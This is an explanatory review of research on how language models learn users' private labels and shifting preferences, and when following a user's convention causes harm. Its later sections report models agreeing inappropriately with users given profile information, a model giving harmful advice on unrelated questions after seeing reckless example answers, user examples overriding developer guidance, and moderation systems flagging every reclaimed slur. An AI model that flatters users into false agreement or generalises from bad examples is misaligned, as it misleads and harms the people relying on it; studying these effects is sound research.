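The older convention may remain in the model's internal states after the user changes it. Jiao and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to detect particular rules in those states. When three demonstrations followed one arithmetic rule and a fourth followed another, the probes detected signs of both. If the same is true of labels, a model could return to an earlier convention with little new evidence. That would help a user who wanted the old convention back, but it would be a problem for one who had abandoned it permanently.

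The brake heads in Gao and Gao's circuit counteract a simpler bias towards repeating the last label. A model could lack that bias and still favour the latest convention.

### Changes that nobody announces

Every new label in the switching experiments was explicit, but people's preferences often change without an announcement. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes philosophical discussion in the form of questions, then becomes a chief executive and wants direct advice. The user mentions the new job but not the change in preference.

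The benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with about six months of conversation. A model reads the history and chooses which of five replies suits the user now. When a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies fits the old preference.

The best of the 25 models in the main test, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% right, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Scores were low partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models had all answered wrongly without the history. On average, 29.2% of wrong answers matched the old preference, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. Accuracy was also 2.7 percentage points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones. All 25 models showed both effects, but they were small, so outdated preferences account for only a modest part of the difficulty.

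Li and colleagues got clearer evidence from a smaller test of 200 questions, in which they removed everything except the conversations about the old preference, the life event and any later signs of the new preference. The far shorter history didn't help two newer models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 27.0%, compared with 28.5% on the full history, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 58.0%, compared with 63.5%. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised Astra's accuracy by 22 points and Argon's by 11.

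The models could evidently use the new preference once the user had stated it, but they often failed to infer it from the event. The inference was usually possible, since a majority of three people who saw the old preference and the conversation about the event picked the intended new preference on 52 of 60 questions.

Memory tools didn't help. Searching the history for relevant messages lowered accuracy for all five models the researchers tested this way, because a message about a new job doesn't look relevant to a question about conversational style. An agent that took notes on changed preferences and answered from them also did worse than the same model reading the conversations directly. The agent scored 21.5% with GPT-6 Astra and 42.0% with Gemini 4 Argon.

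These results are compatible with the switching experiments, because a model can give too much weight to the latest explicit labels and still miss a change that the user only implies. Relying on the latest explicit statement would produce an outdated answer whenever the user had changed the preference without restating it.

### A slip or a change of mind

Kossen and colleagues treat the preference for recent examples as a departure from how an ideal learner behaves. That is right for a dataset, where the order of the examples carries no information, but in a conversation the order often matters. If a user writes "from now on, urgent messages are hot again", the model should follow that sentence over ten earlier examples of "cold".

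Without an announcement, the right response depends on how often users change their rules and how often they make mistakes. Suppose that a user has consistently called urgent messages "cold", has a 1% chance of changing the convention before each message, and mislabels 5% of messages. If the next urgent message is labelled "hot", the probability that the convention has changed is

0.01 × 0.95 / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.16.

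The label is probably a slip, and the model should keep using "cold". If the following urgent message is also "hot", the probability of a change rises to about 0.8, and the model should switch. A model that switched after the first would usually be wrong, and one that waited for ten would annoy the user. (The rates are illustrative.)

Data on how often preferences really change are hard to find, but Li and colleagues asked 160 people to rate preferences related to a planned event, then to rate them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events, between two and five of the six preferences had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. A model that assumed every life event had overturned a person's preferences would therefore often be wrong. Changes are much more common in the benchmark, where 59% of the questions are about changed preferences, so it may penalise caution about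 assuming a change more than real users would. Labelling rules could change more or less often than these preferences do.

The latest evidence is also a poor guide when it doesn't express the user's current rule. It might be a colleague's message that the user pasted in, or the assistant's own uncorrected mistake. A user might also keep one convention for work and another for home, in which case it is correct to switch between them, and neither replaces the other.

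An assistant could ask when it can't tell whether an unexpected label is a slip. *ConInstruct* (2025) reports that models often don't acknowledge conflicting instructions, but that a prompt can get them to point out the conflict and ask for clarification. The same prompt made them ask when there was no conflict. In the inbox, asking about every unexpected label would defeat much of the purpose of automatic sorting, so the assistant would need to estimate reasonably well whether the user had made a slip.

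## From labels to a person's preferences

A user who has swapped "hot" and "cold" is following a definite rule, so anyone who knows the rule can tell whether a label is correct. Most of what people want from an assistant is less definite. Someone may prefer short replies except on medical questions, but accept a long one when they aren't busy. Such differences between preferences and swapped labels affect how far the results of the label experiments apply to real users.

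### Five differences from a flipped label

Preferences are noisy, which makes them harder to learn. Suppose a person follows their own preference most of the time but does the opposite with probability ε. For an ideal learner deciding between that preference and its reverse, each choice adds on average

(1 − 2ε) ln((1 − ε)/ε)

nats of evidence. This is 2.65 nats if the person is inconsistent 5% of the time, 0.83 at 20% and 0.34 at 30%. To overcome a prior of 4 nats, the learner would need about 2, 5 and 12 choices respectively. (These rates are illustrative.) Noise also limits the score. If the person is inconsistent 30% of the time, even a perfect model of them can predict only 70% of their choices.

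Preferences also usually overlap with common opinion. They are therefore easier to predict than flipped labels, because the model's prior already favours the right answer, but learning is harder to detect. If someone shares the usual view on 85% of questions, a model that ignores the person's past choices and predicts the usual view scores 85%, while one that has learned half of the exceptions scores 92.5%. The exceptions are harder to learn because only a few of the person's past choices show them.

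A preference that depends on the situation is harder to learn than a flip that applies to every message, because the model has to work out which features of the situation matter and has fewer examples of each situation. Thirty examples spread evenly over six situations leave five for each.

People often imply their preferences without stating them, which also makes learning harder. One urgent message labelled "cold" is strong evidence of a swap because there are only two possibilities. But a traveller who picks an expensive nonstop flight may care about the length of the journey, the number of stops or the departure time.

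Finally, preferences have no set of correct answers to check against. Several replies may suit a user equally well, and accepting one doesn't mean the user would have rejected the others. This makes feedback less informative for the model and scoring harder for researchers, who often treat the user's next choice as the right answer and so count the user's inconsistencies as the model's errors.

### Learning from a traveller's choices

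*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can infer a user's preferences from the user's choices. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights and was then told which one the user preferred. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. For each feature, a simulated user had a strong or weak preference for high or low values, or no preference, which gave 624 possible users.

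The researchers compared the models with a program that applied Bayes' rule exactly, and with people who played the assistant for 48 of the users. This table gives accuracy in per cent on new sets of flights, where guessing would score 33:

| Assistant | After 1 round | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 37 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40 | 42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 51 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45 | 58 |
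| People | 39 | 47 |
| Exact Bayesian program | 58 | 81 |

Most models improved little after the first round, and extending the test to 30 rounds didn't help much. People improved more than most models but ended below the best of them. The people and models all performed far below the Bayesian program, so making poor use of choices isn't unique to language models.

The task is harder than a flip partly because there are 624 possible users. Identifying one takes log₂ 624, or about 9.3 bits of information, and a choice among three flights provides at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, so a learner needs at least six choices to identify the user exactly. It can make good recommendations sooner, as the Bayesian program did, but only by combining partial evidence from every round.

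Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three of the smaller models on example conversations. In one version, the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, it gave the Bayesian program's best guesses, which were often wrong in early rounds. Training on the guesses worked better, raising Gemma 2 9B's final accuracy to 76%, compared with 61% for training on the right answers. A likely reason is that the right answer in the first round can't be worked out from anything the user has done, while the Bayesian guess reflects the evidence available at each point.

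The improvement carried over to other tasks. Training only on flights raised Gemma's final accuracy on a shopping task with real products from 54% to 73%.

### When the travellers are real people

Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people to state their preferences and choose flights from five sets. The untrained models did well with these users from the start but didn't improve as they saw more choices. The researchers attribute this to the models' priors, since real travellers tend to want predictable things such as lower prices. Their simulated users were as likely to want expensive flights as cheap ones, so the same priors helped much less.

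The fine-tuned models improved from round to round with real people, but they clearly outperformed the untrained models in only some model families. A user with ordinary tastes may notice little benefit from a model that learns. Among people whose choices perfectly matched their stated preferences, the model trained on Bayesian guesses did much better than the untrained one.

Every assistant did worse with real users than the trained models did with simulated ones, because people didn't always choose according to their stated preferences. The models trained on the Bayesian program's guesses did better than the program itself. The program assumed that users always choose the best flight for them, so one careless choice could rule out their actual preferences.

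*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines more closely how noise affects the trained Gemma models. The model trained on Bayesian guesses agreed with the Bayesian program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the one trained on right answers. Replacing one of the user's choices with a random one did not significantly change either model's agreement, but replacing three lowered it.

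Changing the order of the first four rounds also had no significant effect. Kossen and colleagues found that models favour the latest labels, but in their prompts the labels changed meaning partway through, whereas these users' preferences stayed constant.

Both teams found that models can have more information about a user than their recommendations reflect. Qiu and colleagues had the simulated user ask the model questions such as how much, on a scale of 1 to 5, the user cared about price. Calculating the best flight from the model's answers generally worked better than asking the model for a recommendation. Tsvilodub and colleagues estimated each model's beliefs about the user from its internal states. In the model trained on right answers, these estimates contained information that the model didn't fully use when recommending flights.

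### Predicting one person's labels

Studies of individual raters are closer to the label experiments. Raters often disagree about whether a text is ironic or offensive. Researchers can test whether a model predicts each rater's own label, instead of scoring it against the majority label.

This was one of two tasks in the 2025 Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi) competition. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) describes the system that won overall. Sorensen and Choi trained the base version of Gemma 3 12B with an early version of Spectrum Tuning, then on the competition's own data. To predict a rater's label for a new text, they gave the model a prompt of up to 3,000 tokens containing that person's earlier labels and basic demographic details.

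The four datasets covered irony in social media replies, sarcasm on a scale of 1 to 6, how closely two questions paraphrase each other, and whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives the average number of examples per prompt and the error with different parts of the system removed. Error is the error rate for irony and sentence inference, and the distance from the person's rating for the other two.

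| | Irony | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 16 | 29 | 35 | 29 |
| Full system | 0.289 | 0.156 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| Only one example | 0.305 | 0.185 | 0.216 | 0.321 |
| No demographic details | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.122 | 0.268 |
| No extra training | 0.336 | 0.192 | 0.129 | 0.243 |
| Always the most frequent label | 0.316 | 0.239 | 0.362 | 0.345 |

Reducing the prompt to one example made predictions worse on every dataset. Removing the demographic details made no significant difference on three datasets and a slight difference on the irony dataset, so a person's past labels were much more useful than their age or gender.

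The paraphrase results also suggest that examples in the prompt can add to what the model learned about a person in training. Those prompts included an identifier for each rater, and the model had trained on the same four raters' labels. Even so, removing all but one example nearly doubled the error.

The gains on irony were small. The full system's error rate was 2.7 percentage points below that of always giving the most frequent label. Without extra training, the 12-billion-weight model did worse than that baseline, and the 27-billion-weight version was barely better, at 0.312. Sixteen examples can greatly change how a model uses flipped sentiment labels, but they provide much less information about one person's sense of irony.

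Reducing the number of examples removes information about the task as well as about the person, and this comparison can't separate the two effects. Most of the loss is probably due to missing information about the person, because the full system had already trained on each task. A further test could have replaced the rater's examples with someone else's. The paraphrase and inference results are also less certain than the others because each test had only 50 items and four raters.

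### Offensive text and unfamiliar raters

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei et al., 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 2,614 people's ratings of offensiveness, intimacy, politeness, safety and sentiment. Some versions of the model received the rater's age, gender, race and education, and others received a number identifying the rater.

Demographic details improved predictions for new texts, but the identifying number improved them much more. The details helped mainly for raters with a unique combination of attributes, which suggests the model used them as another kind of identifier. For people whose labels the model hadn't trained on, neither kind of information gave a worthwhile improvement over the text alone.

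A new user of an assistant is in the same position as those unfamiliar raters. Examples in the prompt could solve this because they supply the person's own labels without retraining the model. Orlikowski and colleagues showed that demographic details are a poor substitute for a person's labels, but they didn't test how well a model could learn someone's view of offensive text from examples within a conversation.

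### A pattern that only appears over many examples

*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examines raters' explanations as well as their labels. Two people might choose the same label for different reasons, for example if one focuses on shared words and the other on missing information. The study used two tasks, paraphrase and inference judgments of the same kinds as in the competition, with four raters each.

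A classifier that saw one label and explanation from the inference task identified the rater 57.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Averaging the numerical representations of 50 responses by the same person raised accuracy to 96.4%. Each rater's pattern was stable, but the content of individual items obscured it.

Suppose that every explanation reflects a constant personal tendency of size s and unrelated variation of size σ. Averaging m explanations leaves the tendency unchanged and reduces the variation, so the ratio between them becomes

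s√m / σ.

The pattern is about seven times clearer with 50 explanations than with one. Someone who has commented on three of an assistant's replies has therefore revealed little about their general style, even if each comment was clear. With a private label, however, every example can clearly show the same link between a message and a label.

Even with enough examples in the prompt, models didn't always use them well. With 50 examples, Qwen3-4B matched the target person's inference label 53.5% of the time, compared with 47.2% without examples and 63.8% after fine-tuning on that person's responses. Chen and colleagues then trained the model to favour the person's explanation over one that another rater had given for the same label. This made its explanations more recognisable as that person's but didn't improve label accuracy. Much larger models narrowed the gap between prompting and fine-tuning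 on several measures, but they didn't consistently imitate individual raters better.

### Preferences that vary with the situation

The raters had one task at a time, whereas a user may want different things in different situations. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a researcher who wants a paper to emphasise classical methods when writing with one colleague and computational methods when writing with another. The benchmark has 756 histories of simulated users, each with eight earlier conversations in which the user gradually reveals their preferences through feedback on the assistant's replies. The model is then given a new request and has to infer what the user wants.

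The researchers broke each preference into parts and measured how many the model identified (recall) and how much of the model's answer was correct (precision). Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the ten models, with 64.6% recall and 49.1% precision. When the researchers gave it only the conversations from the relevant situation, its recall rose to 84.5% and its precision to 69.6%. The other models also improved considerably.

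Finding the right examples was a large part of the problem. Among 50 of DeepSeek-R1's worst answers, 86% used preferences from the wrong situation. Llama 3.1 405B made that mistake in 40% of its worst answers, and in another 50% it relied on the request or on common sense instead of the user's history.

HorizonBench found that removing irrelevant conversations didn't help with changed preferences. The difference from CUPID probably comes from what the remaining text contained. In CUPID, the relevant conversations included feedback that expressed the preference, and the new request named the same colleague, place or tool. In HorizonBench, the model often had to infer the new preference from an event such as a new job. Selecting the right conversations helps when they express the preference, but it doesn't help a model that fails to infer the preference from an event.

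Most models in CUPID also did better when the relevant conversations came near the end of the history, much as Kossen and colleagues' models favoured recent labels. They often did best when a preference had changed, because the relevant feedback was then usually recent. Relying on recent conversations would work badly for the researcher with two colleagues if the latest conversation was about the other colleague.

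When the researchers stated the preference directly, almost all the models wrote replies that another model judged to satisfy it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 7.2 to 9.6 out of 10. Inferring the preference therefore seems to have been harder than acting on it. The users were artificial and the models date from early 2025 or before, so these figures don't measure how well current assistants serve real people.

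### One speaker who means more than the words say

In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026), the hard part for the model was acting on information about a partner. It had to build structures from coloured blocks by following two simulated speakers' instructions. An instruction might ask for three green blocks and then "a yellow stack", without giving its height. The natural inference is that the yellow stack should also have three blocks.

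This inference was always right for one speaker, Pragmatic Pia, but for Literal Lisa it was right for only 4 of the 12 incomplete instructions. The model received the correct structure after each attempt, so it could learn which speaker's omissions were safe to fill in. This resembles learning that two users mean different things by the same label.

In one experiment, models rated their confidence from 1 to 4. GPT-5.1 was 0.6 points less confident about incomplete instructions from Lisa than from Pia. The difference was 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.1 for Claude Opus 4.5, and larger for people than for any of the models. The models remained confident about complete instructions from both speakers, so they had learned something specific about Lisa's omissions rather than a general distrust of her. However, some of Gemini's lower confidence carried over to Pia after the speakers changed, which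 rarely happened with people.

In another experiment, models could ask a question before building. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question deducted 5. If a guess has probability p of being right, its expected score is 20p − 10, while asking and then building correctly earns 5, so guessing is better only if p is above 0.75. With accurate estimates of p for each speaker, a model would always guess with Pia, where p is 1, and always ask with Lisa, where p is one third.

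| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

None of the models did this. Gemini asked about nearly every incomplete instruction from both speakers, while GPT-5.1 asked almost no questions, even though its confidence had fallen most with Lisa. If every structure were otherwise correct, always asking would earn 120 points on the 24 incomplete instructions, never asking would earn 80, and asking only Lisa would earn 180.

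People varied how often they asked questions by speaker more than the models did. The half who asked any questions did so on 37.1% of trials with Lisa and 27.5% with Pia. The comparison with the models isn't exact, because people received no answers and lost no points for asking. But it supports the finding from the confidence ratings that people distinguished between the speakers more clearly than the models did.

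An assistant that sorts messages may therefore not ask the user about a label even when it gives that label a low probability. A developer could instead set the threshold for asking in software, using the model's probabilities and how serious a mistake would be.

### Shorthand between partners

People who talk to each other repeatedly also shorten the names they use for things. *Talk Less, Interact Better* (Hua and Artzi, 2024) gives the example of a patient whose long description of a medicine becomes "back meds" after a week of care. Hua and Artzi used a reference game to test whether models develop this kind of shorthand. A speaker describes one of four similar images, and a listener has to pick it out. Each image comes up six times, so the partners can settle on a short name.

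As a listener, GPT-4 became more accurate as its partner's descriptions got shorter, a trend close to that of people. As speakers, none of the five models shortened their descriptions without prompting, and GPT-4, Gemini and Claude made them longer. These three could shorten them when told to, but they kept introducing new words until the researchers also told them to reuse earlier ones.

In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) found the same problem in a game without images, including with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then used television scripts to train two smaller models, Gemma and Llama, to prefer a character's later, shorter name for something over a repeat of the original description. Gemma's messages shrank by 26% over the game and Llama's by 14%. People still did better, averaging 17 characters per message by the end, compared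 with 31 for the trained Gemma.

The human figures leave out the 35.5% of participants whose wording stayed inconsistent. The researchers think these people had misread the instructions. That may be right, but excluding people who didn't settle on a name makes forming conventions look more common than it was in the full sample.

Models can also learn this from simulated games instead of television scripts. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained models through such games with each other, using both the success and cost of each message. With human partners, the models' messages became up to 41% shorter over the game while success rose by 15%. Training on success or cost alone wasn't enough.

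Most of the models' difficulty was in creating shorthand, but a user who introduces a label such as "kip" has already done that, so the assistant mainly has to understand it. The difficulty would matter more if the assistant had to name the categories, since it might call the same group "urgent", "time-sensitive" and "needs reply" on different days.

### Which label findings carry over

A person's own examples can improve a model's predictions about that person. Of the findings from label experiments, this one has the best support elsewhere. It holds for raters' labels and, after suitable training, for real travellers' choices. Training also matters outside label experiments, and many models still favour recent evidence. Larger models generally made better use of raters' examples too, but size didn't make up for a lack of training on the task.

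Models get better at following flipped labels as they see more demonstrations, but most untrained models improved little when shown more of a user's flight choices. A model's high accuracy on flipped labels is also weak evidence of how accurately it can predict a person who is inconsistent or whose preferences depend on the situation.

None of these studies tests whether the models that follow flipped labels best are also best at learning unusual preferences. Testing this would require giving the same models both tasks and recruiting people who consistently disagree with common opinion. Qiu and colleagues' simulated travellers who want slow, expensive flights resemble such people, but they give no reasons, never change their minds and always choose exactly what they want.

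## When a user's convention is harmful or misleading

Even a model that learned every user's preferences perfectly would have to decide which ones to follow. Private labels make this harder because users seldom explain what the labels are for.

### Renaming, changing a standard and hiding a harm

Some conventions only rename things. A user who files urgent messages under "cold" still agrees with everyone else about which messages are urgent. Anyone who knows the rule can translate the labels back without losing information.

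Other conventions change the standard for applying a word. Suppose a user labels "Send me the file today" as "rude" because it has no "please" in it. The word keeps its ordinary sense, but the user applies it to more messages than most people would. A reader can't translate these labels back into ordinary ones, because "rude" now covers both insults and blunt requests. People differ about politeness, so the user isn't making a mistake.

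A convention can also hide harm. For example, the staff of an apartment building might investigate only the messages labelled "hostile". The person who sorts the messages could then label threats against one tenant "friendly" so that nobody acts on them.

### Why the labels don't settle which it is

The same examples can fit all three descriptions. Take these invented ones:

| Message | Label |
|---|---|
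| Come near this house again and you'll regret it | friendly |
| I know what time you leave work | friendly |
| Thank you so much for your help yesterday | hostile |

The user may only have renamed the categories by swapping the two words in a private folder, and may check "friendly" first every morning. The messages may come from a group of friends who exchange mock threats and sarcastic thanks, in which case the user is judging them by the group's standard. Or the user may be the person in the apartment building who wants the staff to miss the threats.

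More examples don't necessarily help. In Bayesian terms,

new odds of hiding over renaming = old odds × P(labels | hiding) / P(labels | renaming).

Hiding and renaming can produce identical labels for every message, in which case the likelihood ratio is 1 and more examples don't change the odds between them. They differ in who reads the labels and what those people do next, which a list of demonstrations doesn't show. A varied set of messages might still reveal the group of friends, who would presumably call a real threat from a stranger "hostile".

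### Guidance that fails and guidance that users undo

Kossen and colleagues concluded from their experiments that developers who guide a model through its prompt may struggle to overcome its preferences from pretraining, and that a user's later input could easily override their guidance.

Both problems can occur in the same conversation. As an invented example, suppose the influences on a model simply add up, its prior is 3 nats against what a developer wants, and the developer's instructions add 4 nats in favour. The margin is then +1, so the model behaves as intended about 73% of the time. If the user's later examples subtract 2 nats, the margin falls to −1 and the rate to 27%. If the prior had been 3 nats in favour of the developer's rule, the same instructions and examples would have left a margin of +5 and a rate above 99%. On these assumptions, guidance is most fragile when the model's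 training doesn't already favour the intended behaviour.

Kossen and colleagues' evidence supports this worry only indirectly, because they tested label demonstrations rather than written safety rules and didn't test models trained with human feedback. Developers now also train assistants to prioritize some sources of instructions over others. Instruction tuning often makes models less steerable, so it could make both a developer's unusual rules and a user's harmful ones harder to impose.

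Disabling the heads that copy false answers wouldn't separate harmful conventions from harmless ones, since both probably depend on them.

### Information about a user can increase misplaced agreement

Adapting to a person can also affect answers unrelated to that person's conventions. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) studied whether information about a user makes models more sycophantic. They counted agreement as sycophantic only when it was inappropriate, such as when a model endorsed a false claim or failed to question a distorted account of a quarrel.

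The researchers wrote 3,298 test messages for 953 simulated people. Each message contains a claim and some pressure to agree, such as flattery or an appeal to authority. The researchers recorded in advance how well supported each claim was. A language model then judged whether each reply should have challenged the claim and whether it did. Its judgements matched human reviewers' on about 92% of the 398 examples they checked.

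Fourteen models answered the messages with different material placed before them. This table gives the average change in the rate of inappropriate agreement, compared with no added material:

| Material before the message | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A one-paragraph profile of the user | +6.97 |
| The profile, then a long conversation with the same user | +3.53 |
| The profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
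| A long personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| A long technical conversation, no profile | −1.45 |

A profile that matched the user increased inappropriate agreement in all fourteen models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so simply having a profile didn't cause the increase. Personal conversations, however, increased inappropriate agreement even when they came from a different simulated person.

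These profiles contained no requests for agreement. A model that adapts to facts about a user may therefore become less likely to correct that user, which would matter if the user then described a threatening message as harmless. However, the profiles and messages were synthetic, and the researchers designed the messages to draw out agreement. They describe the experiment as a stress test, not an estimate of how often this happens in real use. The experiment also didn't include private labels, so it can't show whether learning that "cold" means urgent has any such effect.

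The same study suggests one way training could encourage the problem. The researchers had a language model write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and empathy. One set of criteria rewarded replies that treat the user as the authority on their own situation. They trained a small Llama model on such criteria for 20 values. After 1,000 steps, it agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favoured the opposite of each value. The researchers had picked these 20 values because they seemed likely to increase inappropriate agreement, and 20 values picked at random gave mixed results.

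A user has authority over what "cold" means in their own inbox, but not over whether a stranger's threat is serious. Training that rewards deference in general could make a model worse at distinguishing the two.

### Narrow bad examples and broader bad behaviour

Examples of one kind of bad behaviour can sometimes change a model's behaviour on other subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. They first found it after fine-tuning, and later found that examples in a prompt could also produce it.

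In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro eight answers containing reckless advice about either money or extreme sports. They presented the same answers either as examples of how to respond or as documents to consult, then asked the model 64 other questions. With documents, the rate of harmful answers to these questions stayed below 1%. The rate was 30.0 percentage points higher with the financial examples than with the financial documents, and 31.6 points higher with the sports examples than with the sports documents.

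Some of the 64 questions touched on money or physical risk, which might have made the spread look wider than it was. On 35 questions that touched on neither, the rates were still 28.6% with financial examples and 1.1% with documents. When asked about loneliness after moving abroad, the model recommended cutting off the user's existing social support.

Grok 4.1 showed a smaller effect, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. With a system message telling it to treat the material as untrusted evidence, Gemini gave no harmful answers out of 105 in each of four conditions. The researchers warn that this isn't a general defence, since they didn't test more determined attempts to get around it.

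There is some reason to distinguish a convention from the content it labels. A user who asks an assistant to sort threatening messages is supplying material to classify. If the prompt instead presents bad conduct as the assistant's own way of answering, some models generalise from it. Earlier research that Liu and colleagues cite also found that long runs of bad examples can weaken a model's safety training.

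These results do not imply that harmless relabelling makes models misbehave. When the researchers replaced the reckless advice with safe advice of the same length, harmful answers disappeared, even when the prompt asked the model to continue in the same way.

### Why follow an unusual convention

The simplest argument for following unusual conventions is that people are entitled to organise their own affairs. Nobody has to justify naming a folder "cold", and an assistant that asked for a reason would be tiresome. A user may also have good reasons that they would rather keep private, such as wanting to hide sensitive labels from people nearby by using code words.

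There is a stronger argument for adopting conventions that change a standard. An assistant that refuses a user's standard still applies the one it acquired in training, which may suit some groups of people much better than others.

Reclaimed slurs are a clear example: outsiders use them as insults, while members of the insulted group use them among themselves to express pride or affection. The group's convention contradicts the ordinary hostile meaning, much as a flipped label does. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested how eight language models and moderation systems, along with an older moderation tool, handle such words in 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post.

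The systems agreed poorly with the community. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across all the posts. It was lowest for a slur reclaimed within Black communities, where nearly every system scored below zero. One moderation system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, perhaps partly because its developers designed it for conversations with AI models rather than social media posts.

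Chance and Chang also explained the difference between reclaimed and hostile uses in the prompt. This improved the results of GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and two moderation systems, but worsened those of Llama 3 and another general model. The models changed their explanations more than their decisions. They repeated the supplied definitions, often to argue both sides, and left out details they had mentioned unprompted, such as a playful tone.

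For ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, the researchers added a statement that reclaimed language doesn't violate the policy. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for hostile ones. They describe this as a uniform drop that didn't help the model tell the two apart, which seems slightly harsh because the drop was about twice as large for reclaimed uses. But the statement also made the model more lenient towards real abuse, which is the usual worry about accommodating a convention.

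The general models in this audit are now fairly old, and current ones may do better. Still, the systems often misunderstood speakers by taking their words in the ordinary sense, which weakens the idea that sticking to ordinary meanings is the safe choice.

### Why refuse one

The main argument against following a convention is that labels can affect people who never agreed to it, such as the tenant whose threats are labelled "friendly". A convention that is stricter than usual can also hurt people. If a manager's private sense of "rude" determines which customers get a reply, those who write bluntly, perhaps because English isn't their first language, are less likely to get one.

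Labels can also become false records, even when the user means no harm. Readers need the user's explanation to interpret the labels, but the labels can end up in a spreadsheet or database without it. Someone who later counts 40 "friendly" messages and no "hostile" ones will conclude that nobody made threats.

Another objection is that shared labels lose their value if everyone's assistant uses them differently. If ten colleagues each mean something different by "urgent", they can't compare workloads or hand over messages without translating. This is hardly a problem for most personal folders, but it becomes serious for words that an organisation relies on, such as "safe", "approved" or "paid".

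These objections have considerable force when other people or programs rely on a label, but little when only one person reads and acts on it. A label's oddness is therefore a poor guide to whether an assistant should use it. Using "cold" to mean urgent is very odd but usually harmless, while slightly narrowing the meaning of "threat" would look normal and could do real damage in a school's reporting system.

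### What developers let users change

AI companies publish rules about which parts of a model's behaviour users can change. OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, the company reorganised the document around five values. Its models should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, respect people's agency and show care. OpenAI introduced these values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

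Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes an arrangement in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to those constraints. A new part of the Spec covers how a model should use conversations and memories to understand what people want. Care includes attention to the circumstances of anyone affected and to relevant social and professional norms.

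The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* separated root-level rules from defaults that users or developers could override. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that every instruction has a level of authority, and that when two conflict, a model should follow the letter and spirit of the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found the old and new texts similar in philosophy and practice, according to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), so this structure probably still holds.

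Under such rules, using "cold" to mean urgent seems to be up to the user. A personal standard for "rude" also seems acceptable in a private inbox, though the effect on other people would matter more if the labels determined how they were treated. Labelling threats "friendly" to keep staff from acting on them would conflict with both harm minimization and honesty. Even with these rules, a model has to infer the user's purpose from the available context to tell these cases apart.

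Anthropic also guides its Claude models with a document it calls a constitution. Under the January 2026 version, businesses that build on Claude can adjust its default behaviour within limits Anthropic sets, and users can adjust it further within what those businesses allow. A short list of hard constraints applies whatever anyone asks. The constitution also calls for more scrutiny of requests that unlock behaviour than of requests to be more careful.

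This last principle suits many requests, but it doesn't fit labels very well, because whether a change is cautious depends on whom a wrong label would harm. A stricter meaning of "rude" or "hateful" sounds more careful, but it can silence people when the label determines whose posts stay visible, as WildGuard's treatment of reclaimed slurs illustrates.

Both companies' documents describe intended behaviour, which may differ from what the models do. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that OpenAI said its current models don't yet fully reflect the October revision.

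### Classifiers that apply a customer's policy

Some products depend on a model following the customer's definitions. A forum for a war game and a children's website need different rules about violence, so a moderation model has to apply each customer's definition of "violent", even when it differs from the one it learned in training.

OpenAI released two models, with about 120 and 20 billion weights, in October 2025. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that they take a written policy and a piece of content, reason about how the policy applies, and produce a decision. A gaming forum could use one to find posts about cheating, or a shopping site to find reviews that look fake. A traditional classifier instead learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled according to the policy, so changing a rule means retraining it.

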